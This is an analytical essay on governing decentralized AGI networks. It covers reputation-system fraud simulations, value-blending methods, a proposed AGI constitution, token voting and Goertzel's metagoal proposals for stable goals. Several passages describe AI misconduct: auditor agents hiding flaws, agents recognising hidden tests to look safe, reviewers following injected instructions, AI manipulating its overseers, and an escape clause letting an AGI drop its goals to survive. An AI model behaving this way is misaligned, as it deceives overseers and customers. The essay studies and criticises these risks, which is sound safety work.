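In the 2019 simulations, up to 1,000 agents traded for as long as six months. A fifth of them were dishonest, with false customers giving perfect ratings to false suppliers. Each dishonest agent made ten times as many purchases a day as an honest one, but its purchases were much smaller. Honest customers chose at random among suppliers with a reputation of at least 0.4 and never returned to one that had cheated them.

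Without a reputation system, honest customers lost 1.1 percent of their spending to fraud. Ratings that ignored payments made no difference. Ratings weighted by payments cut the loss to 0.8 percent when honest purchases were 10 times as large as false ones, and to 0.1 percent when they were 100 times as large. The protection was weakest against the fraudsters who spent the most. Kolonin and colleagues concluded that when fraudulent trade approaches the volume of honest trade, it may be safer to have no reputation system.

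They also found that ratings can't protect every customer, because someone has to be cheated before a bad rating can warn the rest. People can live with that if the harm is a bad translation, but a bad rating comes too late if an agent's first serious offense is helping someone release a virus.

*A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test, in which honest and dishonest participants made purchases of similar size and frequency. Five percent of suppliers and 5 percent of customers were dishonest, and they regularly abandoned their accounts and came back under new names. Two new versions of the system gave more weight to customers who had been in the market longer or had spent more there. The table shows the share of their spending that honest customers lost in a market of 1,000 participants over half a year.

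| Fraudsters changed accounts every | No system | Ordinary ratings | Weighted by payment | Also by time in market | Also by total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Ordinary ratings made losses worse every time. Counting time in the market worked best overall. It cut losses by 96 percent against fraudsters who changed accounts every 10 days, but by only 41 percent against those who stayed for 182 days. A real attacker could open accounts a year in advance, and a program can wait a year more easily than a person can.

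Giving more weight to big spenders brings back a problem the designers wanted to solve. They had criticized blockchains that let the rich gain more and more power. In 2018, to get sensible scores from Ethereum data, they put payments on a logarithmic scale, which narrows the gap between large and small sums. But the 2019 system worked across all the simulated markets only without that scaling.

The agents in these fraud simulations followed fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence about language models. A language-model agent could read the formula, work out whose ratings carry the most weight, and treat those customers better. Making all ratings public, as the 2022 design requires, would help auditors detect this favoritism, but it would also help the agent identify those customers.

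### Has anyone used it at scale?

The 2018 team calculated scores from Ethereum records and from those of Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain. The Steemit scores seemed to match its members' behavior. Later work compared Steemit scores with lists of trusted and blacklisted accounts and found, in a sample of ten, that the reputations of disreputable accounts faded faster. These were useful checks of the calculations, but nobody was using the scores to decide whom to hire.

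There is no good evidence that SingularityNET ever used the system at scale. SingularityNET's public code repository, *Reputation*, describes the work as an "early pre-alpha proof-of-concept", discourages production use and lists no releases. A forum post by Kolonin (Akolonin, *Personal Social Analytics and Reputation Graphs for Discourse Forums*) describes a tool that calculates the scores for online discussion groups. In 2022 Goertzel announced that a new blockchain, HyperCycle, would use SingularityNET's reputation method (Security MEA, *SingularityNET announced Hypercycle initiative at LEAP 2022*, 2022).

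SingularityNET's community has since worked on another reputation system, for votes in its Deep Funding grant program. After four workshops, the DeepFunding Reputation Workgroup had still not agreed on how to check people's contributions, and it listed a technical specification and a prototype as next steps. Photrek, the contractor that took on the project, was still setting out requirements in February 2025, almost seven years after the first design (*Reputation & Voting Weight System*, 2025).

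### Satisfied customers and other people

In the fraud simulations, honest customers who bought a fake service always recognized it and gave it the lowest rating, so the design ruled out undetected fraud. In a real market, an investment agent that hides its losses may earn excellent ratings for years, and those ratings will attract more victims.

The reputation system can spread harmful behavior even when an agent never deceives its customers. Suppose a landlord hires an agent to write letters that frighten tenants into giving up their legal rights. The tenants leave, the landlord gives the agent a rating of 1, and other landlords hire it. The tenants paid nothing, so *G* is 0 for them, and the formula would give no weight to any ratings they submitted.

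Letting outsiders complain would help, but it would also let fake accounts complain without buying anything. The 2018 design has a possible solution, a separate type of rating that people can back by locking up money. That would discourage false complaints, but a tenant facing eviction may have no money to lock up.

The network could also rate an agent's ethics separately from the quality of its work. Suppose ethics makes up a quarter of the overall score and quality the rest. The landlord's agent, with 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for ethics, gets 0.8 overall. An honest agent with 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for ethics gets only 0.75. A minimum ethics score would stop agents from making up for cruelty with good work, but somebody would still have to measure ethics.

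*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026), a draft standard from the company SwarmSync.AI, proposes to measure agents' safety by sending them hidden test prompts. It would add the result as a third part of an agent's reputation. This measure doesn't rely on customer satisfaction, but an agent that recognizes the tests can behave well only during them.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that customers may also drive safer agents out of the market, because an agent that runs careful checks may be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and fees for agents whose work harms others. Both require someone to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, which they admit isn't always possible.

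### Judging agents more capable than the raters

Customers can judge some of an agent's work without being as capable as the agent. Someone who plays chess badly can see that a chess program wins, and a shop owner can see whether a new website takes orders. As agents improve, ratings will remain useful for work like this, where the results are quick and easy to see.

Other work is much harder to judge. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that decentralized markets are emerging in which agents fix software and audit its security, often without central oversight. A customer can run a repaired program to see if the error has gone. But if an auditor reports that a program is secure, the customer has only the report to go on and may give a top rating that day. It might be another two years before attackers find a hole the auditor missed. If the auditor left the hole on purpose,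 a more capable auditor would hide it better, so ratings would become less reliable as agents improved.

Expert reviewers could check a sample of the work. If an agent does 10,000 jobs a day and each review takes an expert half an hour, checking 1 percent takes 50 hours a day. The experts must also be able to spot problems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could overwhelm human checkers with work or manipulate them.

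Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-risk tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. To deter an agent that cares only about money, the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If cheating gains 100 tokens and reviewers catch one case in ten, the deposit must be over 1,000 tokens. If the agent gets better at hiding its cheating and reviewers catch only one case in a hundred, the deposit must be over 10,000. Small developers couldn't afford that, and no deposit would deter an agent that cheats without getting caught.

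The last remedy, AI-assisted review, is the only one likely to improve as fast as the agents. In 2018, Kolonin and colleagues wrote that good reputation scores require AI and that the two would develop together. A reviewing agent could read every line of the security audit, try to break into the program and lower the auditor's score before an attacker found a hole the audit missed. But the reviewer may miss the same things as the auditor if both use the same language model, and it could accept bribes or follow instructions hidden in the work. Tomašev and colleagues want independent organizations to provide these reviewers and test them strictly.

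The 2022 design by Kolonin and colleagues gives human ratings "unconditional precedence" over AI ratings, to stop hostile AIs from taking over the scores. This would undermine AI review in the cases where it matters most. If a reviewing agent finds that an investment agent is hiding losses, but 500 happy customers have given the investment agent top marks, the customers' ratings override the reviewer's. Reversing the rule would fix this case, but then colluding AI reviewers could ruin an honest agent's reputation, and its customers' ratings couldn't protect it. One compromise is to let an AI reviewer suspend an agent until human experts have examined the reviewer's evidence, but this works only while people can understand that evidence.

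## Whose values would the network follow?

Ratings reward agents for doing what the raters want. Suppose half of a network's members want a care agent to tell an elderly woman's children about every fall, and the other half want it to tell nobody without her permission. Honest ratings from both groups could still give the agent no clear guidance. Goertzel would look for values that both sides can accept, and he has helped draft a framework for a constitution to protect those values. Token holders would vote on much of the rest.

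### Blending instead of averaging

Goertzel calls his method coherent blended volition. "Volition" means roughly what people choose, and a blend is a new position that keeps what matters most to each side. In the care agent's case, a blend might have the agent call the children at once if the woman can't get up, and ask her before telling them anything else. Averaging the two views might instead produce a rule to report every second fall, which nobody wants. Goertzel requires the people on each side to agree that the blend keeps enough of their own view.

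The method started out as a task for a computer, which Goertzel described in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). The computer would record each person's goals together with their beliefs, because a goal can mean different things to people who believe different things. It would then search for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- The set is logically consistent.
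- It is compact.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

Someone has to choose how to measure each of these and how much weight to give it. Even "on average" is ambiguous. One option Goertzel mentions is a power average:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the similarities between the proposed set and the sets of *n* people, and *p* is a number the designers pick. Suppose proposal A has a similarity of 0.9 to nine people's values and 0.1 to a tenth person's, while proposal B has a similarity of 0.7 to everyone's. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.70. With *p* = −1, which gives low similarities much more weight, A scores 0.50 and B still scores 0.70. The choice of *p* therefore determines how far the network may go against one person's values to satisfy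 the other nine.

Goertzel considered these free settings an advantage because different groups could derive different goal sets and argue about them. That argument would be more precise than most debates about values, but the method provides no way to resolve it.

Goertzel later dropped the word "aggregated" because people took it to mean an average, and he gave more of the work to people. He modeled this on a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. He wanted internet tools that would let far more people hold such conversations. He also suggested that an AGI could moderate them, summarize the arguments and pick participants who disagree. That would let the AGI influence the discussion that sets its own goals. It could change the blend of values by leaving an awkward objection out of a summary.

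The reading list in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Blended Volition* links the idea to vTaiwan, a public consultation that helped Taiwan's government work out rules for the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and software groups those who vote alike. Statements that win support in every group are good candidates for a blend. But how to regulate Uber is a much narrower question than what an AGI should value, and a government was there to turn the answer into law.

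### What people would want if they knew more

Goertzel was responding to a more ambitious proposal from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a superintelligence to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B would follow his volition rather than his decision.

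Yudkowsky described three things that make such a wish less reliable: spread (how unpredictable it is), muddle (how much it contradicts itself), and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person today). Wishes would count for more if people held them strongly and clearly, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Steering humanity toward one particular future would require much more agreement than ruling one out. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

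In a darker example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie, who unconsciously reminds him of his mother. By the same reasoning, an AI could conclude that Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way, and he thought that discovering such mistakes for oneself is part of being human.

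This is a strong objection to an AI that manages each person's life, but Yudkowsky's AI would act on wishes that humanity shares. Most people, however well informed, would probably want Fred to choose his own wife. Yudkowsky also thought that if one person tries to help another and the other keeps disagreeing, the helper should give way. He didn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence, so Goertzel still had a reason to worry.

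People's wishes may also never converge. Goertzel had seen something similar when he used PLN, Hyperon's reasoning method, to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set much like the original. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version of Yudkowsky's idea and recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

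Blending keeps people's present prejudices along with their other views, and Goertzel expected his method to inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would. Extrapolation might remove the prejudices, but people would have to trust a calculation they couldn't check. Extrapolation does have one clear advantage for people outside the network, because Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity, while a blend can only include people whose views someone has collected.

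### A framework for a constitution

*Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution* sets out how the world might govern AGI as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone. Anneloes Smitsman, who heads the EARTHwise Centre, wrote it with Goertzel, the investor Mariana Bozesan and Laura George of the Oracle Institute. The SingularityNET Foundation and Bozesan's AQAL Foundation paid for the work.

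The process would start with public dialogues about what the constitution should contain. The constitution would then create a Global Governance Council to oversee AGI and a Global Ethics Council to advise it. Participants would include scientists, developers, governments, civil society, Indigenous and marginalized communities, and people speaking for ecosystems. Smart contracts would record votes, monitor compliance with the rules and refer difficult disputes to human mediators.

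Smitsman and colleagues would allow an emergency stop only as a last resort, when an AGI is causing severe harm and violating the constitution. For example, if care agents began hiding serious falls from families and hospitals, a smart contract would detect the breach and raise an alert, and the Ethics Council would advise on the danger. If the case were grave enough, several keyholders, supervised by the Governance Council, would sign an emergency order to stop the agents.

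The emergency power is hard to combine with decentralization. If the keyholders can stop agents everywhere, a small group controls the network. But an order to stop may achieve little if owners can keep running the agents on their own machines. Smitsman and colleagues recognize the danger of control by a small group, and ask how to keep the constitution from becoming "a doorway for abuse of power".

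So far, the constitution has no force. Smitsman and colleagues leave open whether it would need a vote, formal adoption or only signatures. They want a "transparent democratic process" to choose the Governance Council, but they don't say who could vote, how many seats it would have, or what would happen if a large country refused to join. They also ask whether focusing on human values would prevent an AGI from finding better ways to help the planet, so they haven't settled whose values the constitution is meant to protect.

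Under the proposed reputation system, a participant's score would depend partly on alignment with the constitution's principles, and the score could affect voting power. Someone who thought a principle was wrong might therefore have less influence over changing it. Participants could appeal, but whoever heard the appeal would apply the same constitution.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes dividing power more sharply. One part of a network would write the rules for a task, another would carry it out, and a third would check the result and send serious disputes to a Judicial DAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group governed by its members through votes on a blockchain. This division would stop an agent from judging its own work, but the same token holders could still dominate all three parts. Ruan, who works for the foundation behind the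 NetX blockchain and its token, concedes that the proposal needs more theory to explain when everyone should accept a DAO's decisions.

### How the voting rule decides the winner

Smitsman and colleagues want votes to be based on tokens, with limits on the power of rich holders. They suggest capping how many tokens count, taking reputation into account, or using quadratic voting, in which a person's votes are in effect the square root of their tokens, so four times as many tokens give only twice as many votes.

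Suppose one investor holds 1,000,000 tokens and wants care agents to sell patients' data, while 10,000 people with 50 tokens each oppose the plan. The table shows the votes on each side, first when the investor uses one account and then when the investor spreads the tokens over 10,000 false accounts. For the last row, reputation runs from 0 to 1. Each opponent has 0.5, the investor has 0.9, and each new false account has 0.05.

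| Voting rule | Crowd | Investor, one account | Investor, 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of tokens | About 70,700 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Square root × reputation | About 35,400 | 900 | 5,000 |

With one vote per token, the investor wins by two to one. Under the square-root rule, the crowd would beat a single account even if only 142 of its members voted. But the investor could reverse that result by splitting the tokens evenly among false accounts. With 10,000 accounts, each would hold 100 tokens and have 10 votes, though anything over 5,000 accounts would be enough. A cap has the same weakness, since an investor can spread tokens across accounts that each stay below it.

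Reputation protects the crowd only while the false accounts have low reputations. The investor wins again if they patiently raise those reputations from 0.05 to 0.36. Smitsman and colleagues would verify identities with digital credentials and bank-style know-your-customer checks, but the investor could still lend 100 tokens to each of 10,000 real people and pay them for their votes.

### What token holders have voted on

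The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance has tested token voting, mostly on its own mergers. In 2024 Fetch.ai's token holders approved the first merger proposal with 99.8 percent in favor, according to CoinGape, which also reported Fetch.ai's claim that participation was the highest of any vote on its network to that point. A second vote, in April 2024, was on merging in SingularityNET's token, AGIX. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024), a page of voting records, lists 99.55 percent support and 43.79 percent turnout, just above the required 40 percent.

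Holders voted about 242 million tokens, which implies that roughly 552 million were eligible. If holders of 21 million of the voted tokens had stayed away, the vote would have failed for lack of turnout, despite near-unanimous support. These figures count tokens, not people, so they don't show whether thousands of small holders or a handful of large ones decided the result. Near-unanimity is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a holder who dislikes a merger can sell instead of voting.

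SingularityNET's holders voted at about the same time, but Ocean Protocol had not opened a vote when CoinGape's *AI Coins* reported on the other votes. Fetch.ai's announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), names only the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities as having voted. Ocean's holders could still choose whether to convert their tokens, but that choice gave them no say in whether the alliance should exist.

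In September 2024 the alliance voted again, this time on admitting the computing company CUDOS, which then joined. That autumn SingularityDAO, a SingularityNET spin-off, asked its own token holders to approve a merger with two other companies. SingularityDAO (2024) reported that holders cast more than 15 million tokens, 94.78 percent of them in favor, but its press release again omits the number of people who voted.

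None of these votes were about what values an agent should have. SingularityNET's Deep Funding program comes a little closer, because its community votes on which projects get grants and so influences what developers build. But voters can choose to fund a medical agent over a trading agent without deciding how the medical agent should treat a patient.

The alliance's most serious governance crisis began in October 2025, when the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, Ocean said it needed independent "tokenomics", the rules for a token's supply and use. CryptoRank reported that Ocean resigned from the alliance's Singapore company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd. The alliance described itself as decentralized, but it had a company with a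 board, and one of its founding projects could leave by withdrawing its directors.

Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, then accused Ocean of making unauthorized and opaque transfers. Unchained cited Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain payments, as saying that Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million of the alliance's, worth $191 million. Bubblemaps said nearly 270 million of those had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm by October 14. Sheikh offered a $250,000 reward for information about OceanDAO, a body linked to the project. Ocean called the accusations unfounded. Sending tokens to an exchange is usually a step toward selling them, but the transfers alone don't prove that Ocean sold the tokens or that it had no right to.

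The dispute also shows how concentrated the tokens could become. According to CryptoRank, holders had converted 81 percent of Ocean tokens, and about 37,000 holders kept the remaining 270 million. If these figures and Bubblemaps' are both right, Ocean's own holdings made up more than half of the converted tokens. The resulting 286 million alliance tokens exceed the 242 million used in the April 2024 vote. A single holder able to vote with that many could have outvoted everyone else who took part.

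### Whose aims go into the blend?

Goertzel criticizes AI companies for confusing their own interests with humanity's, but token holders' interests also differ from humanity's. Token holders all gain when the token's price rises, even if they agree on little else, and a vote weighted by tokens gives the most influence to those who gain the most. A network that follows its participants' aims under that rule will probably work to keep the price high.

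The elderly woman in the first example may not be a participant. Her children choose and pay for the care agent and perhaps vote on its rules, while she owns no tokens and has never heard of the network. Young children and future generations can't vote either. Smitsman and colleagues try to include people like her by seeking out groups that AGI will affect, but they don't say how much weight those groups' views would have against a token vote.

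AI agents might also become the most important participants. Smitsman and colleagues would collect feedback from AI systems as well as people, and include any sentient artificial life in decisions about AGI. This could be right if some AIs turn out to have interests of their own. But an agent can be copied thousands of times, so giving every mind an equal vote would favor whoever could afford the most copies. Ruan cites a ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one. If each identity had one vote, people would hold less than 1 percent of the total.

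Reserving the vote for humans might not keep them in control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI does these things more cheaply, companies and states have less reason to keep people satisfied, even when every AI does what its owner asks. The losses also reinforce each other, because those who profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and culture, and the new laws can then make people even less important.

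An open network could follow the same course. At first, its agents need people to give them work, correct their mistakes and supply knowledge. Later, most customers are other agents, and agents also write the code, check each other's work and draft the proposals for a vote. The remaining human voters face hundreds of technical proposals a week, so they let their own agents advise them and eventually vote on their behalf. The rules still give people the final say, but hardly anyone uses it. If the people left, the network would keep running and its income would barely change.

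Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and people might resist such a change once they noticed it, by keeping ownership of the agents, taxing them, or requiring humans to decide important matters. The same danger exists in a company staffed mostly by AIs, but a government can impose duties on the company's directors. In a network without an owner, the members would have to vote for limits on the agents that earn them money.

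### Public input at a company

A company can also ask the public what values its AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Participants used Polis, the website vTaiwan used, to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers kept statements with broad support across opinion groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.

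They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles written by Anthropic. The two sets overlapped by about half, but the public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

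The researchers still chose the country and the sample, removed some statements, set the level of support a statement needed, and decided how to word the final principles. Someone would have to make the same decisions in a decentralized network, though its members could at least vote to replace whoever makes them.

OpenAI tried a related approach in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected others, and participants could not overrule its decisions.

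A decentralized network could in principle make the public's decision binding, which neither company did. To do that fairly, it would need to let people who own no tokens vote. It could use the companies' method and invite a random sample of the public, including people who have never used the network, to decide how its care agents should treat patients. Token holders would then have to accept decisions that might lower the value of their tokens.

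## Would the values survive when the system rewrites itself?

Even if the public could decide how care agents should treat patients, and the agents learned those rules well, later versions might not follow them. Goertzel and colleagues expected early versions of Hyperon to change their knowledge and habits of reasoning but not their core algorithms. They expected Hyperon to begin redesigning itself fairly quickly once it passed the human level.

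### How an upgrade could change a value

An upgrade can change a system's values without changing its stated goal. Suppose a care agent's goal is to respect patients' wishes. A new version might merge similar concepts to reason faster, and so treat "didn't object" as "agreed". Or it might save space by deleting old memories, including the corrections that taught it to ask first. In both cases, the agent no longer follows the goal as its teachers meant it.

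Builders notice gains in ability sooner than harm, so they may well keep a version that is more capable but has damaged values. Small risks also add up. If each upgrade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging a value and nothing repairs the damage, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 upgrades is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

A system may also change how it changes itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces programs made of two agents, one that does tasks and one that writes improvements, and each program can edit both. If the improvement procedure includes a check on values, a later version could drop the check because it slows the work.

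### Why Goertzel wouldn't lock the goals in place

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejected four ways to protect an AGI's goals: making the goals, or the code protecting them, impossible to change; building guardrails into the system's motivations; having one AI act as another's guardian; and having several AIs watch each other. He didn't think any of them would work for AGI at or above the human level.

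Goertzel objects to fixed code because the adaptable parts of a system will often find a way around it. Suppose a locked rule forbids a care agent from sharing records with advertisers. The agent could still share them without breaking the rule if its concept-learning component started classifying advertisers as "care partners". An AGI could also get people or other AIs to change the locked code by asking, bribing or bargaining with them. He adds that human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of anyone's values might not be consistent.

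He objects to guardians and mutual watching because having several parties involved guarantees nothing unless they have suitable motives, which he thinks human affairs make clear. Ratings, audits and votes are also ways for participants to watch one another. If he is right, they can't make a network safe when most of its participants have bad motives.

Goertzel holds locks and guardians to a stricter standard than his own proposal. He faults them for not guaranteeing good behavior, then describes his alternative as "a bit fuzzy and slippery" and hopes only that it will strongly bias a system in the right direction. A guardian that catches half of all harmful changes would do that too. His objections are good reasons not to rely on them alone, but they don't show that a system is better off without them.

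### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel instead proposes a metagoal, a goal about the system's other goals. One of his metagoals amounts to "whenever you change your goals, change them less than you did last time". He would build it into the system's motives and its picture of itself, so that the system cares about keeping its goals rather than just being blocked from changing them.

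He bases this on the contraction mapping theorem, a standard result about repeating the same operation. For example, the operation might be "halve the number and add 3". Starting from 0, it gives 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. Starting from 100, it gives 53, then 29.5, then 17.75, and also approaches 6. Each step halves the distance between the two sequences, so they must approach the same number.

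In symbols, let *F* be the operation and *d*(*x*, *y*) the distance between two points. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that, for every *x* and *y*:

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

By the theorem, if the space has no missing points, *F* leaves exactly one point *x*\* where it is, so *F*(*x*\*) = *x*\*. Applying *F* repeatedly from any starting point leads toward *x*\*.

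To apply this to an AGI, Goertzel assumes that someone can measure the distance between two sets of goals. If *G*(*t*) is the system's goals at time *t*, and *N* is the time between comparisons, the metagoal requires:

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*))

If the system's first change moves its goals by 10 units and *c* is 0.5, the next change must be smaller than 5 units, the one after that smaller than 2.5, and so on. The goals therefore never move more than 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 units, from where they began. With *c* = 0.9, the limit is 100 units, so the goals still settle but may end up far from the originals.

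In practice, Goertzel expects new experiences to keep disturbing the goals. The system would settle into small, continuing fluctuations, like a pendulum that friction slows while random knocks keep it moving.

Goertzel's argument has a gap because the metagoal compares a system's latest change with its previous one, while the theorem compares two different starting points. A kind agent and a cruel agent could both follow the metagoal, changing their goals by 1 unit, then half a unit, then a quarter, and settle down as far apart as they started. Goertzel argues that the difference between two such systems would also shrink, but the metagoal doesn't require it.

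It would be bad news if the theorem applied to every possible set of goals, because the kind agent and the cruel one would then end up with the same goals, or the same pattern of fluctuating goals, and careful teaching would make no lasting difference. The useful version is that systems starting near good values stay near them. Goertzel seems to want this, since he told Shapira that people should build an AGI inside the "attractor basin" of compassionate AGIs, meaning the set of starting points that lead to compassion.

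### Standing still or changing slowly

Goertzel uses the term "goal stability" for the aim of keeping top-level goals nearly constant. He compares it to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and judgments until they fit together.

His other aim is moderated goal evolution, which lets goals keep changing as long as they don't change too fast. A care agent might gradually put more weight on patients' privacy as society did, but it couldn't stop caring about privacy overnight. In one version, the goals may move by at most *k* units in each period. This limit gives people time to notice a bad trend, but it doesn't control where the goals end up. If *k* is 1 unit a week and every change goes in the same direction, the goals could move 104 units in two years.

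A system could pursue this in small steps, as with goal stability. Goertzel also proposes a more ambitious method, in which the system simulates many altered versions of itself and looks for ones that meet the limits. Here he relies on a different result, Schauder's theorem. Roughly, if a continuous operation keeps every point of a bounded region inside that region, and the region has no gaps or dents, then at least one point stays where it is. There may be many such points, and the theorem provides no general way to find one, so Goertzel would use machine learning to guide the search.

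He expects this search to have the useful side effect of keeping the system simple enough to predict its own behavior, because it has to do that to choose good changes. People might still be unable to predict it, since a superintelligence might fully understand its own design even if no human auditor could follow it.

Both approaches have versions in which the metagoal can also change, and versions in which the system can even change how it measures distance. These last versions are the riskiest, because a system could make a large change look small by adopting a new measure. To address this, Goertzel requires each new measure to be close to the old one, as measured by the old one.

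Mathematicians proved the underlying theorems long ago, but that doesn't show that a self-modifying AGI would meet their conditions. Goertzel says he has only "roughly sketched" his own proofs that goals would settle, that they would still settle if the metagoal and the measure changed, and that the search would lead to self-understanding. He lists seven ways the basic argument could fail. For example, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, rare disasters might undo years of progress, or the system might gradually work around the metagoal, which is the same weakness he sees in fixed code.

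Goertzel told Shapira he had convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence could probably keep its goals, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. But the values would first have to survive the stage when the system is barely as intelligent as a person, and he hadn't managed to prove that they would. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world.

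His team has taken a simple precaution with OmegaClaw, its experimental family of agents. These agents used to rewrite their own code while running it, and sometimes disabled themselves. Now an agent first tries a change on a clone of itself. This should catch changes that make the agent crash, but not ones that make it slightly less honest, unless somebody tests the clone's honesty.

Goertzel also suggests that an AGI might combine metagoals and switch between them. If it were doing very badly at its ordinary goals, it would favor letting them evolve, even when the conditions for doing so safely weren't fully met. If it couldn't survive or grow under either metagoal, it could abandon both for "more adventurous self-modification".

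The escape clause would remove the protection when the agent most needs it. Suppose honest care agents are losing all their customers to cheaper rivals that sell patients' data. Their honesty threatens their survival, so the clause would let them start experimenting with other goals. People sometimes give up their principles to survive, and Goertzel sees a resemblance to the motives of living creatures. But someone who wants an AGI's ethics to hold under pressure would surely leave the clause out.

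### Goals that grow back

The 2024 metagoals deal only with changes that a system chooses. In *Goals That Grow Back*, a blog post from July 2026, Goertzel extended the idea to forgetting, damage and tampering. He describes three increasingly strong ways to have a goal:

- A stored goal is a sentence somewhere in the system, such as a line in a prompt.
- A stable goal is one that the system's deliberate changes don't carry it away from.
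- A possessed goal is one that the system's normal activity restores after damage.

Goertzel would test whether a system possesses a goal by deleting the written goal and seeing whether the system recovers it. Suppose "ask patients before sharing their records" is deleted from a care agent's goals. An agent that possessed the goal would work it out again from its memory of patients who complained and the reasons they gave, whereas one that had only stored it may start sharing records freely. To pass the test, the recovered goal must also control the agent's behavior as the original did.

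In Hyperon, Goertzel would give each important value its own region of the Atomspace, the system's shared store of knowledge. The region would hold a statement of the value, the memories from which the system learned it, and the links through which it affects decisions. If the statement disappeared, a repair rule would derive it again from the memories. If the statement survived but no longer affected decisions, another rule would reconnect it. Goertzel compares this to how people recover from brain injuries when other parts of the brain take over lost functions.

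The result shouldn't depend on which repair happens first. Developers could test this by checking every way the rules might overlap. If two orders of repair produced different values, Goertzel would conclude that the system had never held a definite value.

Goertzel also wants a running measure, which he calls a dial, of how far the system is from holding a value securely. The dial reads zero when the value is complete and in control, and the reading rises as memories go missing or links break. A system possesses the value only if its ordinary activity brings the reading back down and minor damage never causes a huge jump. Researchers could deliberately damage copies of a system to find out how much damage each value can recover from, which he calls its regenerative depth.

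He would combine this repair with a checkpoint that examines deliberate changes before the system makes them. Repair is still needed because the checkpoint can't stop memories from fading or someone from quietly corrupting them. But a single approved change could be large enough to destroy both a value and the memories needed to repair it, so the checkpoint would compare the disruption from a change with the system's present ability to recover.

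### How far could the goals drift?

A simple model shows why the amount of repair matters so much. Suppose each change, together with any accidental damage, adds at most *m* units to the distance from the original values. Repair then multiplies the total by *r*, so *r* = 0.8 means that 80 percent of the distance remains. After each round:

new distance ≤ *r* × (old distance + *m*)

If the system's distance starts at zero, it is at most *rm* after one round and *rm* + *r*²*m* after two. When *r* is below 1, the distance never exceeds *rm*/(1 − *r*). The table shows the largest possible distance when *m* = 2.

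| Share left after repair (*r*) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1 (no repair) | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | None |

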